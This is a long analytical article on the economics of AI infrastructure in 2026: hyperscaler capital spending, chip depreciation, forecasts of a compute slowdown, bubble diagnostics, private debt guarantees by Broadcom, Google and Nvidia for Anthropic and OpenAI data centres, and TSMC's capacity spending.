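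Spending on data centres has grown by about 1.7x a year, close to the growth of artillery shell production after 2022 and of solar panel production from 2006 to 2011. The number of chips grew faster in 2024. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Nvidia, the largest chip designer, add up to about 1.3 million AI chips in 2023 and at least 3.8 million in 2024. That increase of almost 3x matches the growth of American aircraft output in its fastest years, though no state paid for the chip plants. Nvidia could expand more easily than Boeing because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, already had factories that also supplied phone makers.

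### Revenue from AI

Cloud revenue is rising quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48 per cent. Amazon expects its cloud business, AWS, to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, point out that the cloud companies do not report AI revenue separately and that ordinary services, such as website and database hosting, probably still brought in most of their cloud revenue. Meta rents out little computing power and uses its data centres mainly for its own products, so its return has to come largely from advertising and new AI services. Its executives said in October that Muse, its AI model, was still very expensive to run and would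 become profitable once revenue grew and computing costs fell.

The AI developers' revenue shows demand more clearly. Anthropic's annualized revenue (its latest monthly or quarterly revenue scaled up to a year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's revenue had already grown tenfold in 2025, faster than any other company of its size in history. Epoch AI had less recent data on OpenAI's revenue, but OpenAI's coding models were also proving popular.

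Adding the developers' revenue to the cloud companies' would count some money twice, because when a customer pays OpenAI and OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing, the same dollars can appear as revenue at both. Data-centre owners recover their costs from the developers' payments for compute, which depend on the developers' sales and on how much investors will give them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic was reportedly spending about $6 billion a quarter by the middle of the year. If it kept up at least that pace, the two will have spent more than $70 billion on compute in 2026, some of it with companies other than the four hyperscalers.

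### What a year of spending has to earn

To estimate how much revenue the data centres need, suppose the hyperscalers spend $730 billion in a year, with 65 per cent going on chips and related equipment and 35 per cent on buildings and power systems, the split Alphabet reported for its technical infrastructure in the third quarter. Suppose also that the companies write off the chips over five years and everything else over fifteen.

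| Yearly cost ($ billion) | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and equipment ($474.5 billion) | 95 | 158 |
| Buildings and power ($255.5 billion) | 17 | 17 |
| Total written off | 112 | 175 |
| Total with a 10 per cent return on $730 billion | 185 | 248 |

If the chips last five years, the data centres must bring in $112 billion a year to recover what the companies spent, or $185 billion to also give investors a 10 per cent return. The $185 billion applies only at first, because the return is calculated on the amount still to be recovered, which shrinks each year. These figures exclude electricity, staff and repairs. If the chips last only three years, the $185 billion rises by about a third, to $248 billion.

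This covers a single year's spending. Applying the same method to everything the four companies spent from 2023 to 2026 gives write-offs of about $240 billion a year by 2027, before any return. Most of that cost does not yet appear in their accounts because depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use. Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but recorded only $22 billion of depreciation, and it had another $145 billion of assets not yet in service, as Sean reports. Current profits are therefore a poor guide to whether the investment is paying off.

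Some of the $730 billion is not for AI. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, so about 13 per cent of the four companies' spending that quarter went to other parts of Amazon. The cloud businesses also buy ordinary servers. If a fifth of the total was not for AI, the AI part would need to earn about $148 billion a year instead of $185 billion.

It is uncertain how long the chips will last. Alphabet writes off its servers over six years, longer than the example assumes. Epoch AI found that the typical leading chip was last used to train a frontier model 3.9 years after its release, but older chips can still run models for customers. The recent rental market supports the longer estimates. Hourly rents for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre of older chips from its rival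 xAI. However, those rents reflect a shortage, and when it ends, old chips that use more electricity for the same work will be the first to lose customers.

Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, estimate that the services sold by new AI data centres could soon add about as much to American output as the investment itself has added. That implies the investment would pay for itself well within the life of the chips. But they assume that the new centres are as busy as existing ones and charge the same prices. Fibre carriers could have made a similar calculation in 2000, just before bandwidth prices collapsed. The economists also warn that companies will soon have to replace the chips, which adds to the risk if demand weakens.

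### Will uncertain returns slow investment?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth was likely to slow soon. Investors do not know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they will not pay for it all at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to go further. Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger projects need things that are slower to build.

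| What a developer needs | Scale of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

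On these estimates, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing by about 2.2x a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay that to around 2035. According to the article, the effect could be only half as large, and the first Colossus data centre, which xAI built in 122 days, is a large exception.

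The slowdown had not come by 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute that year as in 2025, faster than the 2.2x growth in the article, and the hyperscalers' capital expenditure kept growing by about 70 per cent. The companies also committed to spending further ahead than one would expect from the argument. Only $213 billion of Alphabet's $924 billion in purchase commitments is due within twelve months, so it has promised to pay for much of the rest before it can know what its current data centres will earn.

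The argument that investors prefer to move in steps holds up better. At 1.7x a year, spending takes more than four years to grow tenfold, and the companies revise their plans every quarter. The article seems to have misjudged how quickly they get evidence about returns. A developer doesn't have to wait for its next data centre to open if customers already want more computing power than its existing ones can supply. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in three months on compute it mostly already had. Physical lead times still matter, as Microsoft's late deliveries and the long wait for gas turbines show.

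Epoch AI makes a newer argument that the leading AI companies' compute growth would be hard to sustain even if investors were not cautious. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute has been growing about 4x a year and Anthropic's probably even faster, while the world total grows about 3x. Their share of the total is therefore rising, and at those rates it would reach about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's. For the industry to keep growing 4x a year, it would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach at least $8 trillion in 2030, which is more than 7 per cent of present world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to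 speed up economic growth dramatically.

### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much slower compute growth would delay AI. They measure progress by the time horizon, a metric from the research organization METR. It is the length of software task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their model links it to compute as follows:

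1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is the compute used for training multiplied by a factor for how good the algorithms are.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Over time, the growth rate of the algorithm factor settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute.
3. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the time horizon must rise as a fixed power of effective compute.
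4. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to that of compute. If one halves, so does the other.

For example, the time horizon grows eightfold in 21 months at the old pace, but the same growth takes 42 months if compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale. Milestones that are further away are delayed longer.

Whitfill and colleagues apply OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending, in which growth continues at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under this projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend suggests. AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests.

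These delays depend heavily on the assumption that compute, not the amount of research labour, limits progress in algorithms. If AI systems could do much of the research themselves and make better use of the same chips, progress could speed up even as compute growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues state that they exclude this possibility. They test part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but use much the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

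The forecast also assumes that OpenAI's plan will hold. A company projects slower growth when it expects to be short of money, chips or customers, and it can revise the plan if those expectations change. The projected slowdown starts only around 2028, so fast growth in 2026 does not contradict it. The paper is most useful as an estimate of the effects of a slowdown, whatever its cause.

### Shortages and forecasts that were too low

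The best evidence against an early slowdown is that customers want more compute than they can get. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Chip rental prices have also risen, which is stronger evidence than a statement from a company that sells computing capacity. However, fibre carriers also said supply was scarce in 2000, shortly before the glut.

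Epoch AI considers two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, the most likely cause of the shortage. Both rely on investors as well as customers for money, and some of those investors are also their suppliers. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A shortage today is also weak evidence of demand for the capacity that companies have ordered for 2028 and later.

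Forecasts of the build-out have so far been too low. The hyperscalers' guidance for 2026 rose from over $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in October, and the slowdown that Epoch AI expected in 2025 had not arrived. This record is a reason to doubt confident predictions that investment is about to stall. It is weaker evidence about revenue, which depends on customers as well as on the companies' own spending decisions.

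### Diagnosing a bubble

Some people who call the AI boom a bubble are talking about share prices, and others about empty data centres. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, sort the diagnoses by method and examine what each can establish.

The most direct way to judge an asset's price is to compare it with the asset's fundamental value, which is the sum of the cash it will produce in future, discounted for time and risk. But small changes in the assumptions can change this value a lot. A company that will produce $10 billion of cash next year, and whose investors require a 9 per cent return, is worth $250 billion if that cash grows by 5 per cent a year for ever and $333 billion if it grows by 6 per cent. A price of $300 billion would be 20 per cent too high in the first case and 10 per cent too low in the second, and nobody can know the right growth rate in advance.

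Statistical tests avoid this by using only prices. One family checks for periods of explosive price growth, and another for growth that is faster than exponential, with swings that come increasingly close together. Such patterns have appeared before crashes, but they can also appear when investors learn good news in quick succession. Wang and Chen cite research showing that after a sharp rise in an industry's shares, a crash becomes more likely but average returns are not necessarily lower. Measures of sentiment, such as the tone of news coverage or the number of new share issues, can detect enthusiasm but not whether it is justified.

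The remaining method is to estimate whether capital expenditure will pay for itself, as in the example of the $730 billion. It is the most relevant to whether companies will keep building, since share prices can fall while data centres stay full. Its results depend on how long the chips last, how busy they are and what customers will pay. Wang and Chen also cite a Goldman Sachs model in which AI capital expenditure rises from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Although spending doubles in this model, it grows only about 1.16x a year, a sharp slowdown from the recent 1.7x.

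Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. They see the most risk in highly valued private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. The largest listed suppliers have better support from actual revenue. Nvidia took in $75.2 billion from data centres in a single quarter. But that money comes from the companies building the data centres, so it is good evidence of how much they are spending but not of whether they will recover it.

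## Private guarantees for the data centres of Anthropic and OpenAI

Hyperscalers can sign contracts for data centres years ahead because suppliers trust their income from search, advertising and shopping. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable income, so companies that profit from their growth have started to guarantee their payments. Lenders have put up nearly $50 billion for computing that Anthropic will rent, and Broadcom or Google has promised to cover losses on most of it if Anthropic stops paying rent. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion on a campus in Ohio for OpenAI.

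A promise of this kind, called a backstop, moves the risk of an empty building from the lender to someone better able to bear it, roughly as the wartime leases did for aircraft makers. But Broadcom, Google and Nvidia all sell to the AI market, so a slump that stopped the rent payments could hurt them too.

### How a rental contract becomes a loan

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces most of the financing to banks, insurers and private-credit funds, which want predictable returns. A five-year lease sets how much Anthropic will pay and when, but they still have to judge whether a company with such a short record will be paying in the fourth year.

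A bigger company can reduce that doubt by agreeing to cover part of any loss. It puts up no money at the start, unlike the telecoms manufacturers of the late 1990s, which lent to their customers directly. Lenders then accept a lower interest rate, and some who would otherwise refuse agree to lend.

### Google's chips and Broadcom's backstop

The largest deal pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. A gigawatt here measures the electricity the equipment can draw, and would supply up to 750,000 American homes. The deal works as follows:

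1. Lenders led by funds of the investment firm Apollo commit $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction.
2. AI XPV buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loans.
4. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, a chip company that supplies the TPU systems, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.
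5. If a sale does not raise enough, Broadcom pays what AI XPV still owes on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it. Epoch AI expects the lenders to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. Broadcom's exposure grows with each delivery and then shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent.

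The debt comes in three tranches, or groups of loans with different rights.

| Tranche | Amount ($ billion) | Interest rate | Repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 point above US Treasury yields | before B | yes |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | after A1 and A2 | no |

Suppose Anthropic stops paying when AI XPV owes $20 billion on the two A tranches and $3 billion on B, and the racks sell for $12 billion. The A lenders receive $12 billion from the sale and $8 billion from Broadcom, so they lose nothing. The B lenders lose all $3 billion. If the racks sold for $22 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would get back $2 billion. How much Broadcom pays and the B lenders lose depends heavily on the price of used AI chips, which would probably be low if a leading AI developer had just failed.

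The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion, that gap is worth $660 million a year, and the amount falls as Anthropic pays down the debt. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first.

The interest saving may still understate how much Broadcom mattered. The calculation assumes that somebody would have lent the other $24 billion at 8.5 per cent, but investors lent only $4.5 billion without support. If few others were willing, Broadcom mainly increased the size of the loan rather than lowering its interest rate.

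*Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, provides a second comparison. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, paid 5.9 per cent on part of a loan supported by Meta's credit, only 0.9 points more than the yield on Meta's own five-year bonds. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield about 10 per cent. This gap also overstates the value of Meta's support, since unsecured lenders have no claim on particular equipment, but four points can determine whether a project is worth building. In SemiAnalysis's model of a chip-rental business, raising the cost of borrowing from 5.62 to 10 per cent cuts the pre-tax profit margin from 14.8 to 5.4 per cent.

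### Five data centres and Google's backstop

Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

| Project | Sponsor | Computing load (MW) | Debt ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.2 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.7 |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.3 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.3 |
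| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | 5.7 |
| Total | | 1,428 | 15.2 |

Each project company leases its data centre to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. The project company uses the rent to repay its lenders, and Google covers part of the lenders' loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

The terms vary from site to site. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack has a ten-year lease that it can extend twice by five years. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the developer.

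Google's support for each building starts only when that building's lease does. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf, which has promised to fund the buildings' completion. The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75 per cent, two percentage points more than the main tranche that Broadcom supports. Epoch AI attributes the difference to possible construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

The chip and data-centre loans total $49.7 billion. Only the $4.5 billion B tranche, about 9 per cent of that, has no support from Broadcom or Google.

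### Guaranteed prices for smaller cloud companies

Nvidia offers a different kind of backstop to neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Lenders usually want a neocloud to have a five-year contract with a hyperscaler, or a hyperscaler's guarantee, before they finance its chips. This makes it hard for a neocloud to serve start-ups, which often want to rent for a year or less. Nvidia agrees to rent the chips itself at set prices, typically for six years, if the neocloud cannot find enough other customers.

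Nishball and colleagues give an example in which the guaranteed price is $3.68 an hour per chip in the first year and customers pay $6.75. The neocloud keeps the first $3.68 and shares the other $3.07 with Nvidia. If Nvidia's share is 40 per cent, Nvidia gets $1.23 and the neocloud earns $5.52 in all. The guaranteed price falls over time and averages $2.36 over the six years.

| Outcome in SemiAnalysis's model | Yearly return on the project |
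|---|---|
| Short rentals, no backstop | up to 40.7% |
| Short rentals, with backstop | 25.4% |
| Nvidia is the only customer | zero or slightly negative |

Lenders base the loan on the worst of these outcomes. They want the chips' yearly income, after running costs, to be at least 1.3 times the year's interest and repayments. If the guaranteed prices would leave a neocloud with $1.3 billion a year, it can take on debt with yearly payments of up to $1 billion. The loan usually covers 70 to 80 per cent of the equipment's value, so the owner of a $10 billion cluster has to find $2–3 billion elsewhere.

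This contract comes closest to guaranteed demand of all the private ones. Under it, a neocloud with no ordinary customers could repay its lenders and roughly break even. In exchange, the neocloud gives up part of its profit in good years, much as wartime aircraft makers accepted thin margins.

The programme was still small in mid-2026. SharonAI, an Australian neocloud, had a guarantee worth $4.88 billion for up to 40,000 chips, and Firmus had one for a 360-megawatt cluster in Indonesia. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, had been making similar offers since 2025 to rent back chips for which a cloud company could not find customers.

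### The Ohio campus

Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI is far larger, and Nvidia more than halved it before signing. On 26 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported talks on a guarantee of about $250 billion. OpenAI wanted to lease a 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio, partly on federal land, from SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating. Nvidia's credit would therefore stand in for OpenAI's.

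The $250 billion would have covered the lease and some construction costs but not the chips. Nvidia was also considering financing $350 billion of chip purchases, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5 per cent during the day after the report, a drop that Fortune (2026) attributes to worries about circular financing.

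On 14 August the Journal reported that Nvidia would initially back only half the site, for less than $120 billion. Nvidia scaled back because investors were concerned about its own risk, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. In *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026), Alan Howard, an analyst at the consultancy Omdia, said Nvidia had been "sticking their neck out a bit too far". Earlier that month Nvidia had announced partnerships with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, a move that would spread such risks more widely.

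Nvidia signed the guarantee on 17 August, with a ceiling of $105 billion. It announced that it would support the land, power and buildings for 4.25 gigawatts of computing, with an option on a further 3.75 gigawatts (Nvidia, 2026). It also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, and the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems. The 10 gigawatts in the earlier reports appear to be the total electricity supply, of which about 8 gigawatts is for the computers.

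Most of the reduction came from Nvidia backing less of the site. The amount per gigawatt of computing fell by only a fifth, from about $31 billion under the original $250 billion figure to about $25 billion in the signed deal. If Nvidia takes up its option on similar terms, its ceiling will rise to almost $200 billion.

### When Nvidia would have to pay

*Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) summarizes the terms from a filing that Nvidia made on the day it signed. Nvidia owes nothing unless OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell. Nvidia generally pays only the shortfall between "the guaranteed minimum value of a lease" and the amount recovered (filing quoted in Universal Asset Owners, 2026). OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia.

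Suppose the guaranteed value of one lease is $10 billion when OpenAI fails. If a new tenant signs a lease worth $7 billion, Nvidia pays $3 billion. If no tenant appears and the building sells for $4 billion, Nvidia pays $6 billion. In either case, OpenAI would owe Nvidia that money, but an insolvent company would probably repay little of it.

Some news reports described the deal too broadly or too narrowly. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reported that Nvidia had agreed to spend as much as $105 billion, but that is the most it could owe after a default. Dina's headline was that Nvidia was backing the buildings and not the rent. Nvidia's own explanation, *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, describes support for defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as a commitment on residual value. The formula in the filing also starts from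 the value of a lease, so the guarantee does protect part of the rent. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* reports that the agreement covers construction, power and transmission costs. Nvidia attached the agreement to its next quarterly report with the tenant's name blacked out.

Nvidia's later disclosures are consistent with these terms. Its *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary*, published in August, repeats the $105 billion ceiling and adds that the guarantees take effect in phases as data centres become ready. Peddie, in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, reports that Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028, and that its exposure falls as OpenAI pays rent. In November Nvidia again said its support would start gradually as projects were built. It had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes'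 *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

But its other guarantees have grown. In August, Nvidia put the maximum on its existing guarantees of neocloud leases at $3.5 billion. By late October, the maximum on all its guarantees was $118 billion, about $13 billion of it outside Ohio. Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in August that the company planned to support nearly two gigawatts for another leading AI developer. That plan may account for some of the increase.

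The Ohio project could still be late or smaller than planned. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely on existing power infrastructure. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and construction is due to last until 2032. Development also depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. OpenAI starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available. If a building is never finished, OpenAI owes no rent on it and Nvidia's guarantee for it does not take effect. SB Energy and its lenders carry most of the construction risk.

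### Comparison with state guarantees

| Guarantee | Length | Limit | When the guarantor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wartime plant lease | life of the lease | cost of the plant | during construction |
| German feed-in tariff | 20 years | none | whenever the panels produce power |
| Broadcom, for Anthropic's chips | 5-year lease | $29 billion | after a default, if a sale of the racks falls short |
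| Google, at Lake Mariner | 10-year initial lease | varies by site | after Fluidstack defaults |
| Nvidia, for neoclouds | usually 6 years | a set price per hour | when other customers are lacking |
| Nvidia, in Ohio | 20 years | $105 billion | after a default, if a new lease or sale falls short |

The private guarantees compare well with state guarantees in length. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio lasts as long as the German solar tariff did, and far longer than the recent American missile contracts. Broadcom's support lasts only as long as a five-year lease, but AI chips may earn little after that.

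Private guarantees are much smaller relative to the industry than the US government's wartime spending on aircraft plants, most of which it paid for. Nvidia's $118 billion and Broadcom's $29 billion in guarantees together equal about a fifth of what the four largest hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026 alone, and the guarantees are spread over many years. They matter most to the companies that cannot pay for data centres from their own profits.

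The conditions are also stricter. The American government paid for its wartime plants at the start, whereas Broadcom and Nvidia pay only after the tenant has defaulted and a new lease or sale has failed to raise enough. This lowers the guarantor's expected cost, which is why a private company can afford to guarantee so much.

The greatest weakness of the guarantees is that Nvidia, the guarantor, itself depends on demand for AI. Data centres provided 93 per cent of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026, or $107.6 billion of $115.8 billion. Kress expects AI developers to provide about a quarter of its business next year, according to Fortune (2026). The State of AI, an industry website, argues that OpenAI's insolvency would probably coincide with weak demand from other AI developers and nervous lenders, so the Ohio guarantee would come due just when the site was hardest to let. Nvidia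 would be losing chip sales at the same time. It held $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities in July, about half its ceiling on guarantees. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company had promised suppliers and customers a total of $540 billion by November.

Nvidia responds that another cloud company, business or AI developer could take over the site, since so much software runs on its chips. This is plausible if OpenAI fails because customers have moved to Anthropic or Google, which would then need more computing power, but much less so if customers are spending less on AI in general. Nvidia's guarantee therefore protects well against the failure of one company but poorly against a slump across the industry. In 1945 the American government could absorb losses across the whole aircraft industry because it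 could tax and borrow, and its income did not depend on selling aircraft, whereas Nvidia's depends on selling AI chips.

Google is a more independent guarantor because most of its revenue still comes from search and advertising. But its parent, Alphabet, has huge commitments for its own expansion, and an AI slump would leave it with spare capacity too.

States can also cut back their support, as Spain did when its solar tariffs became too expensive. Nvidia scaled back its Ohio plan for a comparable reason, though the burden there was on shareholders rather than taxpayers and electricity users. In both cases, support already under contract was safer than the support developers hoped to get for the next project.

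### Circular financing

Critics call these arrangements circular because the supplier helps pay for its own sales. Michael Burry, an investor who was betting against Nvidia's shares, responded to the July talks with "around and around we go". Nvidia says the Ohio deal is not circular because OpenAI will pay the lease.

OpenAI plans to pay its rent with customer revenue and investor capital. Rent paid from customer revenue reflects ordinary demand, regardless of who guarantees it. The arrangement becomes circular to the extent that suppliers provide the money, and Nvidia invests in leading AI developers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said his only regret is not investing more and sooner.

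Nvidia still has a strong commercial reason to offer the guarantee. It expects $150–200 billion in revenue from each generation of chips in the 4.25-gigawatt phase. At its recent gross margin of 75 per cent, one generation would earn it $112–150 billion before overheads and tax, which is more than its maximum liability under the guarantee. The site could take several generations of chips over twenty years.

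That profit depends on OpenAI being able to buy the chips as well as rent the building, and the signed guarantee covers only land, power and buildings. If outside lenders or OpenAI's customers pay for the chips, Nvidia could lose the whole $105 billion and still make a profit. If Nvidia finances the chips itself, as it was reportedly considering in July, a default would also cost it much of the sale price, putting it in a position like that of the telecoms manufacturers.

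### Will finance limit the growth of compute?

Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for the leading developers. Its best evidence is that much of the debt was arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged, so lenders were backing a much smaller company. Anthropic's growth since then should make the next loan easier to raise. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, another investment firm, describe the chip deal as the first on a platform that should finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and others by 2028.

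Nishball and colleagues are more worried, and expect finance to become one of the main obstacles to making compute widely available. They find that the willingness to lend "drops off almost entirely" outside five-year deals backed by a hyperscaler, and hyperscalers cannot guarantee trillions of dollars of other companies' projects. They forecast that AI debt will exceed $7 trillion by 2029. SemiAnalysis sells data and advice to lenders in this market, so it benefits if they believe the market will be huge and hard to judge. Still, the interest rates it reports support its claim that lenders highly value a strong guarantor.

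Epoch AI studied a leading developer whose suppliers were eager to help it, while SemiAnalysis focuses mainly on neoclouds and their smaller customers over several years. But the leading developers also rely on only a few guarantors. The first Broadcom deal borrowed $34.5 billion for a little over one gigawatt. At that price, 20 gigawatts would require borrowing up to $690 billion. To guarantee the same share of that debt, Broadcom would have to cover about $600 billion, twenty times its present commitment. Repayments would reduce the amount outstanding, but probably not by enough if most of the chips arrive within two years.

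Growth on that scale would need new guarantors, or lenders who don't require guarantees. SemiAnalysis describes Nvidia's programme for neoclouds as a stopgap while lenders learn to value AI chips and judge the companies that rent them out. A few neoclouds already avoid the need for a guarantee by charging customers up to the full contract price in advance, which can pay for the chips without a loan, but this works only while compute is scarce. For the leading developers, the best sign of progress would be a larger unsupported tranche in the next chip deal, at a rate closer to what Broadcom's lenders accept.

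## Whether chip makers expand on the strength of AI orders

A promise to rent a data centre does not by itself pay for a chip plant. Broadcom's backstop for Anthropic covers racks of finished chips, and Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio covers land, power and buildings. Other companies own the factories that make the chips and decide how much to build. The most important is TSMC, which makes about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's capital spending has roughly doubled since 2023, while capital spending by the four largest hyperscalers has grown almost fivefold.

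### From the AI company to the toolmaker

| Buyer | Supplier | What the buyer has promised | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | data-centre owners | rent | 5–20 years |
| Alphabet | chip, power and other suppliers | up to $924 billion of purchases | $213 billion due within a year, the rest later |
| Nvidia | TSMC, memory makers and others | purchases and reserved capacity | varies |
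| Chip designers | TSMC | product plans and demand forecasts | at least 2–3 years ahead |
| TSMC | toolmakers | equipment plans, shared well in advance | varies |

Customers' commitments become less firm further up the supply chain. Anthropic owes rent on its chips whether or not it uses them. In its 2026 earnings calls, TSMC described forecasts and product plans from its customers, but no contract that would pay for an idle factory. When its board approved another $40.9 billion of investment in November, the company based the decision on forecasts of market demand and its own technology plans, according to 金融界's *台积电董事会批准约409.27亿美元资本预算 用于长期产能扩张* (2026). TSMC will be left with unused capacity if demand falls short of those forecasts.

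Nvidia's promises are firmer. Excluding guarantees, its commitments to suppliers and customers exceeded $400 billion by November 2026. A year earlier, Nvidia reported about $50 billion of supply commitments, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Commitments on this scale protect suppliers against a sudden cancellation. But they also cover memory, packaging and assembly, and a chip order ends long before a factory's useful life does.

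### TSMC's capital spending

The TSMC figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and the 2023 figure is calculated from the three-year total given there. The hyperscaler figure for 2027 is Fitzgerald's forecast.

| Year | TSMC ($ billion) | Annual multiplier | Four hyperscalers ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 30 | – | about 150 |
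| 2024 | 29.8 | 1.0x | about 250 |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 1.4x | about 425 |
| 2026 | 60–64 (budget) | 1.5x | 720–740 |
| 2027 | 75–90 (analysts' forecasts) | 1.2–1.5x | about 1,000 |

TSMC started 2026 with a capital spending budget of $52–56 billion and a forecast that sales would grow by close to 30 per cent. It raised the budget in July. In October it raised the sales growth forecast to 44 per cent but left the budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported.

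The company has given no figure for 2027, saying only that its spending from 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than the $101 billion of the previous three years. That commits it to little, since the 2026 budget alone is about 60 per cent of that amount. The analysts' forecasts in the table come from 华尔街见闻, which reports an average of $75 billion and a high of $90 billion, from UBS. By November the average had risen to about $80 billion, according to 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*.

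The approvals by TSMC's board also point to faster growth. They reached about $146.6 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). That is more than twice the year's budget, because approved spending may take place over several years.

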